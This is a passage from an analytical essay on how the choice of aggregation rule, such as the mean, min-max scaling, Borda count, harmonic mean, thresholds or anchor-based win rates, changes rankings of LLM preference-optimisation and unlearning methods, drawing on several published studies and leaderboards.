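or 0.62 percentage points, which is more than the whole distance between the best and worst methods on MATH.

That figure applies to a single model's score. Two models that answer the same problems can be compared more precisely, because they will get many of the same ones right. SFT solved 23 more MATH problems than SGRPO. That lead is significant at the 5% level only if the two models got different results on fewer than about 138 of the 5,000 problems, which would require nearly identical results. SGRPO's lead of about 48 problems on GSM8K is significant if the models differed on fewer than about 600 of 1,319, a much easier condition to meet. The GSM8K scores are also averages over three training runs per method, and SGRPO's worst run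 (57.47%) beat SFT's best (55.19%). The same check isn't possible on MATH, where each method was evaluated only once.

SFT's win under two of the rules therefore depends on a column that may be almost entirely noise. If SGRPO had solved eight more MATH problems, it would have tied with SFT on Borda points, and with 18 more it would have come first on the min-max mean. SFT would have needed to solve 160 more to come first on the raw mean.

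If the five methods were equally good at MATH, all 120 possible orders on that test would be equally likely. With the GSM8K order held fixed, adding the Borda points from the two tests would put SGRPO, the GSM8K leader, alone in first place in 51 of the 120 cases, tied for first in 24 and behind another method in 45. Random results on MATH would therefore deny SGRPO an outright win more often than not.

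Even more oddly, the min-max mean can turn a difference of one problem into the largest possible gap on a test. If all five methods had solved the same number of MATH problems, MATH would not have affected their order. If SFT had then solved one more, it would have scored 1 on MATH and the others 0, and SFT would have beaten SGRPO by 0.91 to 0.50.

More tests don't necessarily help. Li also ran the models on three tests of general reasoning, called ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, on which the methods differ by less than one point. With all five tests in the table, the first places are:

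| Rule | GSM8K and MATH | All five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | SGRPO | SGRPO |
| Min-max mean | SFT | SGRPO |
| Borda count | SFT | KTO |

KTO wins the last cell with 13 points to SGRPO's 12.5. If the two had swapped places on HellaSwag, where KTO leads by 0.02 percentage points, SGRPO would have won by 13.5 to 12. SFT, which was first under two rules, falls to third under Borda and fourth on the min-max mean. Li concludes from the same three tests that training on arithmetic neither helped nor harmed general ability, and notes that even the lowest average, SimPO's, is within a standard error of the untreated model's. The methods barely differ on these tests, so the tests should hardly affect the ranking, but they make up three fifths of the Borda count.

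### The case for each rule

The raw mean works best for this table. Both tests report the percentage of problems solved, so their units are at least of the same kind, and a test on which the methods barely differ has little influence. The order of two methods also never depends on a third method's scores. However, MATH hardly affects the result, and someone who cares about competition mathematics might object that half a point there is harder to gain than half a point in school arithmetic. That is a reason to give MATH a larger weight and state it. Readers can then judge whether a MATH point is worth eight GSM8K points, the ratio needed to put SFT first.

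The best argument for the min-max mean comes from welfare economics. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, start from a case devised by the economist David Pearce. Under one option, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer the first option, so a majority would choose it. That choice is appalling because one toy matters so little compared with a life, but the children's preferences between the two options don't include that information. Peitler and Schlag supply it by adding more options, each with a different one of the four children dying. Compared with those outcomes, the difference between 1,000 and 1,001 toys is almost nothing.

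They then ask which rules can take such context into account. They require the overall preferences to be consistent even when the options are lotteries, everyone to count equally, and an option to rank higher than another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. Finally, removing an option from the pool must leave the order of the others unchanged if, for each person, that option is neither better than the best of the rest nor worse than the worst. They prove that among rules that use only the options in the pool, only relative utilitarianism, the welfare economists' version of the min-max mean, meets all these requirements. Dhillon and Mertens required this stability only for options that everyone finds exactly as good as the same lottery. Here the lottery may differ from person to person, so the requirement covers many more options.

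In Li's table, KTO is neither best nor worst on either test, so dropping it leaves the other four methods' min-max scores unchanged. Each of those four sets one of the four reference points, which are the best and worst scores on each test.

The toy example supports the rule less than it seems to. If the pool contains only the two original options, each of the four children gives 1 to the first and 0 to the second, and the min-max total is 4 to 1 in favour of letting the fifth child die. The rule gives the humane answer only when the pool also contains much worse options, which stretch the scale. A second theorem by Peitler and Schlag removes this dependence by requiring that the order of two options not change with the pool. Its rule sets the worst and best of all *possible* options to 0 and 1. For tests marked in per cent, where a possible method might solve every problem or none, this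 rule is the raw mean. On the same table, SFT therefore wins under the first rule and SGRPO under the second.

Because min-max averages depend on the extreme scores, including a failed run can change which method ranks first. CISPO, one of the three online methods, failed in training and scored 5.23% on GSM8K at this size, and Li did not run it on MATH. If it had scored between 26.50% and 27.04% on MATH, including it would have widened the GSM8K range and increased SFT's min-max lead over SGRPO. If it had scored below about 20.4%, including it would have widened the MATH range enough to put SGRPO first.

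The case for rank points is that they assume little about the scores. *Vote'n'Rank* objects to adding up scores because doing so assumes that a score measures how good a system is and not just which of two is better, that such measures are comparable across tests, and that strength on one test can make up for weakness on another. Ranks avoid the first two assumptions. Borda points still let a high place on one test make up for a low place on another, and they add the assumption, stated by Rofin and colleagues, that the step from first place to second counts the same as the step from second to third. On MATH, the step from SFT to SimPO is 16 problems and the step from SimPO to KTO is four.

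Colombo and colleagues used simulations of 20 systems on 20 tasks to argue for the Borda count. They reversed the true order of the systems on some tasks, and the mean put more than three quarters of all pairs in the wrong order once two to five tasks were reversed, depending on how much the systems differed. A two-stage Borda count, applied first within tasks and then across them, reached the same error only after ten or eleven. They also multiplied the scores on one task by a constant, which cannot affect ranks but, if the constant is large enough, lets that task determine the mean. They report that a factor of two was enough to produce an error above 90%. This is hard to explain from the set-up as described, since all the tasks shared one true order and doubling a noisy copy of it should not reverse the ranking. The general point about scale does not depend on that figure.

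The choice mattered less on real leaderboards. Colombo and colleagues had one score per task for three benchmarks, and the mean and the Borda count ranked the same system first on all three. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.92 on GLUE, 0.91 on its successor SuperGLUE and 0.82 on XTREME, a multilingual benchmark. The largest difference they describe is a system on XTREME that was third by the mean and sixth by the Borda count.

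They also rejected the compromise of normalising first and then averaging, because it would not capture how difficult each task is. That is true, but ranks do not capture difficulty either. They further justify the Borda count on the grounds that it approximates the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that disagrees with the tests on as few pairs of methods as possible, which is slow to compute for large tables. For Li's two tests, the Kemeny consensus is easy to find, but it isn't unique. The tests agree on five of the ten pairs, and any ranking that keeps those five in the agreed order is equally good. The raw mean's order and the Borda order both do this, so the Kemeny consensus gives no reason to prefer SFT to SGRPO. Borda's two-point margin comes entirely from where KTO and SimPO ranked on MATH.

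Rank points also make it harder to win by training on the test, as Gordienko and colleagues showed, but this advantage is smaller near the top. On the BIG-Bench Hard leaderboard, the share of models that could reach first place by training on at most five of the 24 tasks was 0.98% under the arithmetic mean, 0.49% under the mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. The concern is different in a controlled study like Li's, where every method trained on GSM8K problems. The GSM8K column therefore measures how well each method learned its training task, while the MATH column measures whether that learning carried over. Someone choosing a method for a new domain would want the GSM8K result, while someone hoping for a generally better reasoner would want the MATH result. On this evidence, no method stood out on MATH.

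### Model size, answer format and random seeds

A reader who settled on one rule would still face differences that no rule can repair. SimPO came last of the five offline methods (those that learn from fixed data) at 1.5 billion parameters, with 38.67% on GSM8K. At 7 billion it came first:

| Method | 1.5 billion | 7 billion, strict marking | 7 billion, flexible marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.36 | 76.42 | 80.29 |
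| IPO | 52.24 | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| KTO | 51.15 | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| DPO | 49.08 | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| SimPO | 38.67 | 85.82 | 80.97 |

Nine of the ten pairs of methods change order between the first two columns, all except IPO and KTO. Li attributes the reversal to model size. The 7-billion-parameter models used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so LoRA was another possible cause. To separate the two, Li trained SFT, DPO and SimPO with and without LoRA at 3 billion parameters and found differences of at most 1.56 points.

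The ranking changes in the last column, which uses flexible marking. Strict marking accepts an answer only in the prescribed format, while flexible marking looks for a number elsewhere in the text. With flexible marking, SimPO drops to fourth of the five at 7 billion parameters, DPO comes first, and SFT stays last. Li says that format drives the reversal at this size. SFT's fall from first to last therefore remains under either marking method, but SimPO's rise from last to first mostly reflects how well the model follows the answer format. The LoRA check has the same weakness, because at 3 billion parameters the untreated model scored 10.69% with strict marking and 62.93% with flexible marking. The strict scores there mainly show whether a model followed the format.

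SGRPO came first or second at 1.5 billion parameters but was not tested at 7 billion, because it needs two processors per run. "Best at 7 billion" therefore means best among fewer methods.

Repeated runs were also less informative than they appeared, because Li discovered that the software that orders the training examples had ignored the random seed. Almost all the supposedly separate runs of the offline methods were therefore identical. Retraining at 1.5 billion parameters with the fault corrected did not change the methods' ranking, but it lowered SimPO's score from 43.44% to an average of 38.67%. The corrected reruns covered only the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models. At 7 billion, SimPO leads DPO by 1.97 points, less than half the drop in SimPO's score at 1.5 billion.

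The experiment with 20 versions of DPO is another reason to be cautious about small differences. None was significantly better than the original, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. ORPO had the highest average on GSM8K, 53.89% against 49.76% for plain DPO. The p-value for that difference was 0.013, which would be below the usual threshold of 0.05 if this were the only comparison. Because there were 19 comparisons, Li lowered the threshold to 0.0026, so the difference was not significant.

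Li's test did not show any of the 19 other versions to be better than DPO, but it could have missed a gain of three or four points. That is too weak to support what Li infers, that new loss functions bring negligible gains and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO. AlphaPO scored eight points below DPO and was still not significantly different, so the test cannot detect moderate effects. By the printed standard deviations, ORPO would have needed a lead of more than six points to be significantly better than DPO. Li puts the chance of detecting a one-point difference at 80%, but one point is about the size of the standard error in the comparison with ORPO. Twelve of the 20 versions also reportedly finished training with identical losses for all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the printed spread in accuracy of at least 0.6 points for every version.

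In a larger study, this time on alignment tasks, plain DPO also came near the top. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using a summarisation task and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They named a leading group of five rather than a single winner: IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and a method that imitates the best of several sampled answers. PPO was not in the group.

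The two studies ran DPO differently. Spangher and colleagues collected new preferences during training, whereas Li used a fixed set of pairs. Spangher and colleagues also tried up to three values for each of three settings per algorithm and found that the lowest learning rates usually worked best. For DPO, the best was $10^{-7}$ on every task. Li trained every method at $10^{-6}$ and used the published defaults for the settings specific to each variant. The models and tasks differ too much to use one study to correct the other, but a different learning rate could have changed the scores in Li's table before any aggregation rule was applied.

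## Which aims are counted and whether a strength may offset a weakness

Both tests in Li's main table measure mathematical skill, so letting a good score on one offset a poor score on the other does little harm. Comparisons of safety methods usually mix aims that are less alike. For example, a method for making a model forget private records should remove the records, leave no sign that they were ever there, and keep the model useful. Anyone who ranks such methods has to decide which of these aims to count and whether success on one can offset failure on another.

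### From full offsetting to none

The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means and the minimum all belong to one family, the power means:

$$M_p = \Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_t s_t^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

The formula gives the arithmetic mean when $p = 1$ and the harmonic mean when $p = -1$. It approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0. As $p$ approaches $-\infty$, it approaches the minimum, which scores each method by its worst result.

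The lower $p$ is, the less a strength can make up for a weakness. Suppose a method scores $s_u$ on its strong aim and $s_t$ on its weak one. To make up for a small loss on the weak aim, it needs a gain on the strong aim that is larger by a factor of

$$\Big(\frac{s_u}{s_t}\Big)^{1-p}$$

For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the factor is 1 under the arithmetic mean, 9 under the geometric mean and 81 under the harmonic mean. Under the minimum, no gain on the strong aim is enough. An invented pair of methods shows the effect on a ranking:

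| Method | Aim 1 | Aim 2 | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Y | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

X leads under the first two rules and Y under the other two.

The harmonic mean of two scores $a$ and $b$ is $2ab/(a+b)$. If $b$ is much smaller than $a$, this is close to $2b$. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.01 give 0.0198. Raising the 0.9 to a perfect 1 still gives 0.0198 after rounding, while raising the 0.01 to 0.02 almost doubles the result. With $m$ aims, the harmonic mean can never exceed $m$ times the lowest score.

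This means the ranking can depend on where zero lies on each scale. Adding 0.1 to both methods' scores on aim 2 changes their harmonic means to 0.33 for X and 0.29 for Y, so X now ranks above Y. The difference between them on aim 2 is still 0.15, but Y's score is now 1.75 times X's, down from 2.5 times. A harmonic mean therefore makes sense only if a score of zero is about equally bad in every column.

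### Eight ways to make a model forget

The unlearning comparison by Dorna and colleagues uses TOFU, a benchmark built on facts about 200 invented authors. It tests eight methods for making a 1-billion-parameter Llama model forget some of these facts after it has learned them all. GradDiff lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten while training as usual on the rest. NPO and SimNPO do much the same, but their loss, adapted from DPO, has less effect once an answer has become unlikely. IdkNLL and IdkDPO teach the model to reply that it doesn't know, and AltPO teaches it plausible false answers. UNDIAL lowers the model's confidence in the words to be forgotten, and RMU pushes the model's internal representations of the targeted material in a random direction.

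Each method gets three scores between 0 and 1:

- The memorisation score measures forgetting, so higher means less memory. It combines four measures, each subtracted from 1: how little of an answer the model needs to see before it can complete the rest, how many of the answer's tokens it predicts correctly, how probable it finds a paraphrase of the answer, and how far it prefers the right answer to a similar wrong one.
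- The privacy score uses four membership inference attacks, which try to tell from a model's confidence whether a text was in its training data. A method scores well if the attacks get the same results on its model as on one that never saw the forgotten facts.
- The utility score combines knowledge of the remaining authors, of real authors and of the wider world with a check that answers about the forgotten authors are not gibberish. The starting model scores 1.

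Harmonic means combine the parts of each score, and another harmonic mean combines the three scores.

Dorna and colleagues describe this as the ranking procedure of a 2025 competition, but the last step is different. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, explain how the competition ranked its entries. A harmonic mean combined 12 measures of what each model still knew from the material it should forget and the material it should keep. The privacy score was

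$$1 - 2\,|\text{AUC} - 0.5|$$

where AUC is the success rate of a membership attack, with 0.5 for pure guessing. Utility was accuracy on MMLU. The final score was the arithmetic mean of the three, so a strength could offset a weakness after all.

The table's three scores and both harmonic means for the eight methods come from Dorna and colleagues. Its other results are recomputed from the rounded scores, with each tie counted as half a Borda point.

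| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic | Harmonic without privacy | Arithmetic | Minimum | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.650 | 0.32 | 16 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.527 | 0.47 | 9 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.510 | 0.27 | 7 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.547 | 0.06 | 12.5 |
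| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.393 | 0.08 | 7 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.523 | 0.06 | 12 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.523 | 0.06 | 11.5 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 | 0.588 | 0.003 | 9 |
| Never trained on the facts | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.767 | 0.31 | – |

Under a harmonic mean, SimNPO, GradDiff or RMU can come first, depending on which aims are counted. With forgetting, privacy and utility all counted, SimNPO comes first and GradDiff last. Without privacy, GradDiff comes first and SimNPO sixth (the rounded scores give SimNPO 0.48 instead of the published 0.49). Without utility, RMU comes first with 0.48, compared with 0.42 for SimNPO. Without forgetting, SimNPO stays first.

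The ranking also depends on the rule used to combine the scores. The arithmetic mean, which the competition used, lifts GradDiff from last place to second. The geometric mean puts it last again and has the same top four as the harmonic mean. The minimum puts RMU first, since its three scores are closest together. The Borda count keeps SimNPO first but drops RMU from second to a tie for fifth with GradDiff. RMU has the lowest utility of the eight methods, so it gets no points for utility, and its middling score on forgetting earns it only three.

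### What counts as enough forgetting

The last row of the table helps to decide between these rankings. It shows a model that never saw the facts, which is the result unlearning is meant to reproduce. That model scores only 0.31 on forgetting, because it can still guess many of the words in an answer from the preceding words and will sometimes prefer the right answer by luck.

GradDiff's 0.97 therefore means that its model did far worse on the forgotten facts than a model never trained on them, not that it forgot three times as well. This can defeat the purpose, since an attacker who finds a model unusually uncertain about one person can infer that someone deleted that person's data. The forgetting score rewards this overshoot, although the privacy score penalises it. The methods are attempts to imitate the never-trained model, so a ranking should not place several of them above it. Without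 the privacy column, however, that model would rank behind six of the eight methods, and under the minimum it would rank behind RMU and SimNPO.

One way to repair the forgetting column is to score each method by its closeness to 0.31. A method scores 1 at that value, and its score falls linearly to 0 at either end of the scale. From the printed scores, SimNPO gets 0.99, UNDIAL 0.87, RMU 0.77 and GradDiff 0.04. SimNPO now leads all three columns, so every rule ranks it first, with or without privacy. GradDiff ranks last under both the arithmetic and harmonic means, with or without privacy. Most of the disagreement about these two methods therefore came from what the forgetting column measured, rather than from how the scores were averaged.

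The never-trained model is not the right target for every use. TOFU simulates a request to delete personal data, where any sign of the deletion is a leak. A developer who wants a model to forget how to make a weapon may not care if it ends up knowing less than a model that never read about weapons. For that purpose, more forgetting is better, the privacy column is mostly irrelevant, and a ranking like the one that puts GradDiff first is more reasonable.

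### Broken models with respectable averages

The argument against letting a strength offset a weakness is strongest when failing at one aim makes another trivial to achieve. *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compares ten unlearning methods on models that handle both images and text. Its overall score is the arithmetic mean of forget quality, utility and robustness to attempts to recover the forgotten material.

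One of the ten, gradient ascent, trains the model away from the answers it should forget, with no term to protect its other abilities. The resulting model scored zero on six of seven general benchmarks and had a utility of 0.066. Because a model that can't answer questions also can't reveal what it was meant to forget, it had the second-best forget quality (0.774) and the best robustness (0.881). Its overall score was 0.574, ahead of the method SMFA at 0.546. Chen and colleagues warn that their arithmetic mean allows this kind of offsetting and that rankings depend on the aggregation rule.

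When the scores are recomputed with a harmonic mean, gradient ascent falls to last place with 0.17. GradDiff, called GD in the paper's table, had tied for first with MIP-Editor at 0.647, but its lower utility drops it to fifth, with 0.589 compared with MIP-Editor's 0.612.

SPQR's harmonic mean guards against the same kind of offsetting. With an arithmetic mean of three aims, a method that scores 1 on two and 0 on the third still gets 0.67. A hospital that must delete patient records, for example, cannot accept a model that leaks them, however well it does everything else.

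But a harmonic mean cannot correct for a score that fails to measure its aim. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the untreated model, which had forgotten nothing, scored 0.687 on forget quality, close to the 0.696 of the model that had never seen the material. As a result, the untreated model's overall score of 0.622 beat three of the ten unlearning methods, and it would beat four under the harmonic mean.

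### When one column decides everything

When a rule forbids offsetting, any column with scores near zero largely determines the overall score, and that column may be the least reliable. At GradDiff's scores in the TOFU table, a small loss in privacy outweighs a gain in forgetting about 88,000 times as large. The privacy score is a harmonic mean of results on four attacks, so a poor result on just one of them could have pulled it close to zero.

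Dorna and colleagues also tested 12 measures of unlearning, including these four attacks. They checked whether each measure could distinguish models that knew the facts from models that didn't, and whether its results held after they compressed the model's weights and retrained the model on the forgotten facts. The attacks, which make up the column that most affects the harmonic ranking, did well on the first test but had the four lowest scores for robustness, between 0.48 and 0.57. Extraction strength, which measures how much prompting a model needs to complete an answer, scored 0.79.

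Such a score can change greatly from one test set to another. For a competition entry, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, merged a model that had forgotten too much with one that had forgotten too little. In their own test, the merged model scored a nearly perfect 0.997 for privacy and 0.806 overall. On the organisers' hidden data, it scored 0.048 for privacy and 0.487 overall, while the other two scores hardly changed. The entry finished second to one that scored 0.706, which it would have beaten if its privacy score had not fallen.

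Xu and colleagues suggest that differences between the two datasets may explain the drop. A harmonic mean would have exaggerated it, from 0.72 to 0.12, and placed the entry fourth instead of second among the five leading teams.

The privacy formula also does not show the direction of the error, because AUCs of 0.024 and 0.976 both give a score of 0.048. An AUC of 0.024 would mean that the model was suspiciously bad at the forgotten texts, while 0.976 would mean that it still remembered them. Ramakrishna and colleagues took the low score as a sign of incomplete removal, but the more aggressive of the two merged models had an AUC of 0.022 in the team's own test, which points to too much forgetting.

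Other damage did not appear in any column. When asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in, the merged model produced a string of sixes. It scored 0.35 on 50 such general-knowledge questions, compared with 0.88 for the starting model. Yet its MMLU accuracy in the local test was 0.480, close to the 0.494 that the organisers measured before unlearning.

### A minimum standard instead of an average

The competition dealt with its most serious kind of failure by setting a threshold. A 7-billion-parameter model needed an MMLU accuracy of at least 0.371, which was 75% of the starting model's. One team, SHA256, had the highest final score, but its model had lost much of its general ability:

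| Team | Forgetting and retention | Privacy | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA256 | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |

The organisers disqualified SHA256, and AILS-NTUA won. A harmonic mean would also have put AILS-NTUA first, by 0.65 to 0.52, without any threshold.

The arithmetic mean needed this help because MMLU scores occupy so little of their scale. A team whose MMLU score fell from 0.494 to about 0.25, the level of pure guessing, would lose only 0.08 in the final score. Correcting MMLU for guessing would alone put AILS-NTUA ahead by 0.644 to 0.630.

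A threshold has advantages over both means. It makes the requirement explicit, such as losing no more than a quarter of the model's accuracy, so readers can dispute it. Noise does not change whether a method comfortably above the threshold passes. If the threshold is fixed and the final score is an arithmetic mean on fixed scales, adding another method cannot change the order of two methods that pass.

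A small change in the minimum score can change which methods are excluded. On the OpenUnlearning table, a minimum utility of 0.75 would exclude only RMU, and GradDiff would stay second under the arithmetic mean. A minimum of 0.80 would also exclude GradDiff and UNDIAL. Dorna and colleagues themselves used 0.80, but only to choose models for testing their measures. Entrants who know the minimum can also aim just above it. Ramakrishna and colleagues found most entries above the MMLU threshold and suspected that teams had deliberately stopped unlearning before their models fell below it.

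A threshold protects only the aims that have one. The competition set no minimum for privacy, so a team with a privacy score of 0.048 placed second and a team with a score of 0 placed fifth. If failing on an aim should disqualify a method, a threshold for that aim expresses this better than a harmonic mean, which also lets small differences near zero determine the order of methods that have all failed. But whoever sets the threshold has to justify it, preferably before seeing which methods it excludes.

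### Which version of each method enters the table

These tables show one trained model per method, chosen from several. Dorna and colleagues allowed 27 tuning trials per method and kept the version with the best harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. They left privacy out because measuring it requires a model retrained without the forgotten data, which a real developer would not have. This is realistic, but it means they chose each version by two aims and then ranked it by three. If GradDiff had a gentler version with better privacy but less forgetting, they would have passed it over.

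Chen and colleagues chose a version of each method by its arithmetic mean of forget quality and utility, using the same data on which they reported the results. They caution that reusing the data may make the scores optimistic and that small differences mean little. They also tried 27 settings for some methods but only three for gradient ascent. The best version of gradient ascent averaged 0.42 on the two selection scores, worse than the untreated model's 0.55.

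Tuning may matter more than the aggregation rule. *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new method and compared it on TOFU with the same eight methods, applied to a Llama model of the same size. The last column shows the eight methods' places, recomputed with a harmonic mean and without the new method.

| Method | Privacy, Dorna and colleagues | Privacy, Kwon and colleagues | Place, Dorna and colleagues | Place, Kwon and colleagues |
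|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.63 | 0.92 | 1 | 2 |
| RMU | 0.50 | 0.68 | 2 | 5 |
| UNDIAL | 0.48 | 0.23 | 3 | 6 |
| AltPO | 0.06 | 0.95 | 4 (tie) | 1 |
| IdkNLL | 0.17 | 0.06 | 4 (tie) | 8 |
| NPO | 0.06 | 0.95 | 4 (tie) | 3 |
| IdkDPO | 0.06 | 0.78 | 7 | 4 |
| GradDiff | 0.003 | 0.15 | 8 | 7 |

Some of the difference may come from the definitions. Kwon and colleagues use a forgetting scale on which the never-trained model scores 1 instead of 0.31, and the untreated model's privacy score is 0.004 instead of 0.10. But a rise from 0.06 to 0.95 suggests that the versions of NPO and AltPO were very different models.

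In this second table, the arithmetic and harmonic means agree on the first six places. The four leading methods score at least 0.77 on every aim, so they have no serious weakness for a strength to offset. GradDiff does badly again, this time because it kept most of what it was supposed to forget, scoring only 0.18 on forgetting. The version that Dorna and colleagues chose had forgotten far too much.

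## Comparing every method with a single reference model

Many papers on preference optimisation test how well a model answers open-ended requests, which have no answer key. Researchers show a language model two answers to the same prompt, one from the method under test and one from a fixed reference model called the anchor, and ask it to pick the better one. They rank the methods by win rate, the share of prompts on which each beats the anchor.

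AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard made this procedure popular. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both anchor and judge. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts that people submitted to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers. Using an anchor greatly reduces the number of judgements. Comparing 22 models in all possible pairs on 750 prompts needs 173,250 judgements, while comparing each with one anchor needs about a tenth as many.

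A fixed anchor also gives a stable ranking, because adding or removing a method doesn't change how often the others beat the anchor. But the order of any two methods still depends on which model is used as the anchor.

### How two methods swap places

Suppose a judge ranks the answers of methods A and B and two possible anchors, R and S, on three prompts, and is consistent on each prompt.

| Prompt | Order, best first | Beat R | Beat S |
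|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, R, B, S | A | A and B |
| 2 | R, B, S, A | neither | B |
| 3 | B, A, R, S | A and B | A and B |

Against R, A wins on two prompts and B on one, so A ranks first. Against S, A wins on two and B on all three, so B ranks first. In a direct comparison, B beats A on two prompts of three. B's win over A on prompt 3 doesn't affect either anchor's ranking, because both methods beat both anchors there.

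In general, ignoring ties, A's lead over B in win rate against an anchor R is

$$\frac{\#\{A \text{ beats } R,\ R \text{ beats } B\} - \#\{B \text{ beats } R,\ R \text{ beats } A\}}{\text{number of prompts}}$$

If the judge is consistent, a prompt affects the difference between A's and B's win rates against the anchor only when the anchor ranks between them. The numerator of that difference has the same formula as a newcomer's effect on the gap in rank points, with prompts in place of tests. Ranking by one anchor keeps that effect but discards the direct comparison between A and B.

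An inconsistent judge can cause the same problem on a single prompt. Its preferences are non-transitive if it prefers A's answer to B's, B's to R's and R's to A's. Comparing A and B only with the anchor R then ranks B higher, although the judge prefers A's answer to B's.

### How often judges are inconsistent

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such cycles in AlpacaEval. They showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results, since judges often favour an answer because of its position. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, preferences among three models of similar strength were non-transitive on 8.45% of prompts, compared with about 4% for three models of clearly different strength. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, the figure was 21% to 23% in every case.

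These percentages include near-ties, such as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. Without a separate category for ties, GPT-4 Turbo's 8.45% falls to 2.86%. On 67 of the 68 prompts behind the higher figure, at least one verdict depended on the order of the answers. In this test, only the remaining prompt supports Xu and colleagues' argument that judges also have inherently circular standards. Asking the judge to reason before deciding made it less sensitive to order but raised the number of non-transitive prompts from 68 to 153.

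*Who can we trust?* (2026) describes cycles in judges' comparisons as pervasive. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds that they mostly reflect indecision between close answers and are a poor guide to how well a judge ranks. One small judge, Gemma-3-4B, was almost entirely indecisive on close pairs but still produced a ranking comparable to those of much more consistent judges.

Averaging over prompts removes most cycles. Xu and colleagues found none among the overall win rates of 20 models when they used both answer orders. When they used a random order and a single call to the judge, they found one cycle, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

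The rankings still depended on the anchor. When each of the 20 models served as anchor, only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings put 61% of the models in the same place. The team attributes this to non-transitive judgements, but a perfectly consistent judge could produce the same pattern if different models did well on different prompts, as in the example above.

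### Twenty-two anchors compared

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice of anchor matters. Five open-weight judges compared every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0 (500 difficult prompts and 250 creative writing prompts), making 866,250 comparisons in total. For each judge, the team built one ranking from all the pairs and 22 more rankings, each using a different model as the anchor.

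They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, it ran from 0.957 to 0.818. Since 22 models form 231 pairs, the best anchor put 5 pairs in the wrong order and the worst put 21. Six of the anchors were:

| Anchor | Tau with full ranking | Pairs reversed, of 231 | Tau with human ranking | Informative prompts |
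|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 5 | 0.514 | 57.8% |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 6 | 0.486 | 61.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.913 | 10 | 0.457 | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.870 | 15 | 0.381 | 53.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 20 | 0.448 | 50.9% |
| o3 | 0.818 | 21 | 0.324 | 45.5% |

The strongest model, o3, was the worst anchor, and models near the middle of the ranking were the best. As an anchor, o3 ranked last with all five judges, whether the results were compared with the full ranking or with the human votes from Chatbot Arena. The evidence against weak anchors is less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly as bad as o3 with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, but better than average with two other judges.

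The team repeated the test on AlpacaEval with 11 models. The worst anchor was the very weak Falcon 40B, at 0.600. The second worst was a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, at 0.782. AlpacaEval's standard anchor is also a GPT-4 Turbo preview.

Agreement with the full ranking measures consistency more than accuracy. DeepSeek-V3's full ranking had a tau of only 0.495 with the human ranking, and six single anchors produced rankings closer to the human one. Judging anchors against the human ranking also changes the case for particular mid-ranked models, since Qwen3 32B was the best anchor on that measure.

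### Informative prompts and the number needed

The last column of the table explains much of the difference. A prompt is informative about two models if they get different verdicts against the anchor. If a share $p$ of models beat the anchor on a prompt and the rest lose, two randomly chosen models get different verdicts with a probability of about

$$2p(1-p)$$

This is 50% when half the models beat the anchor and 18% when a tenth do. The judges in the study also distinguished slight wins from clear ones, so o3 Mini could exceed 50%.

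Against o3, every other model lost on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Across the 22 anchors, informativeness accounted for 59% of the variation in agreement with the full ranking, but it was not the only factor. Gemma 3 27B, the best anchor, was slightly below the middle in informativeness.

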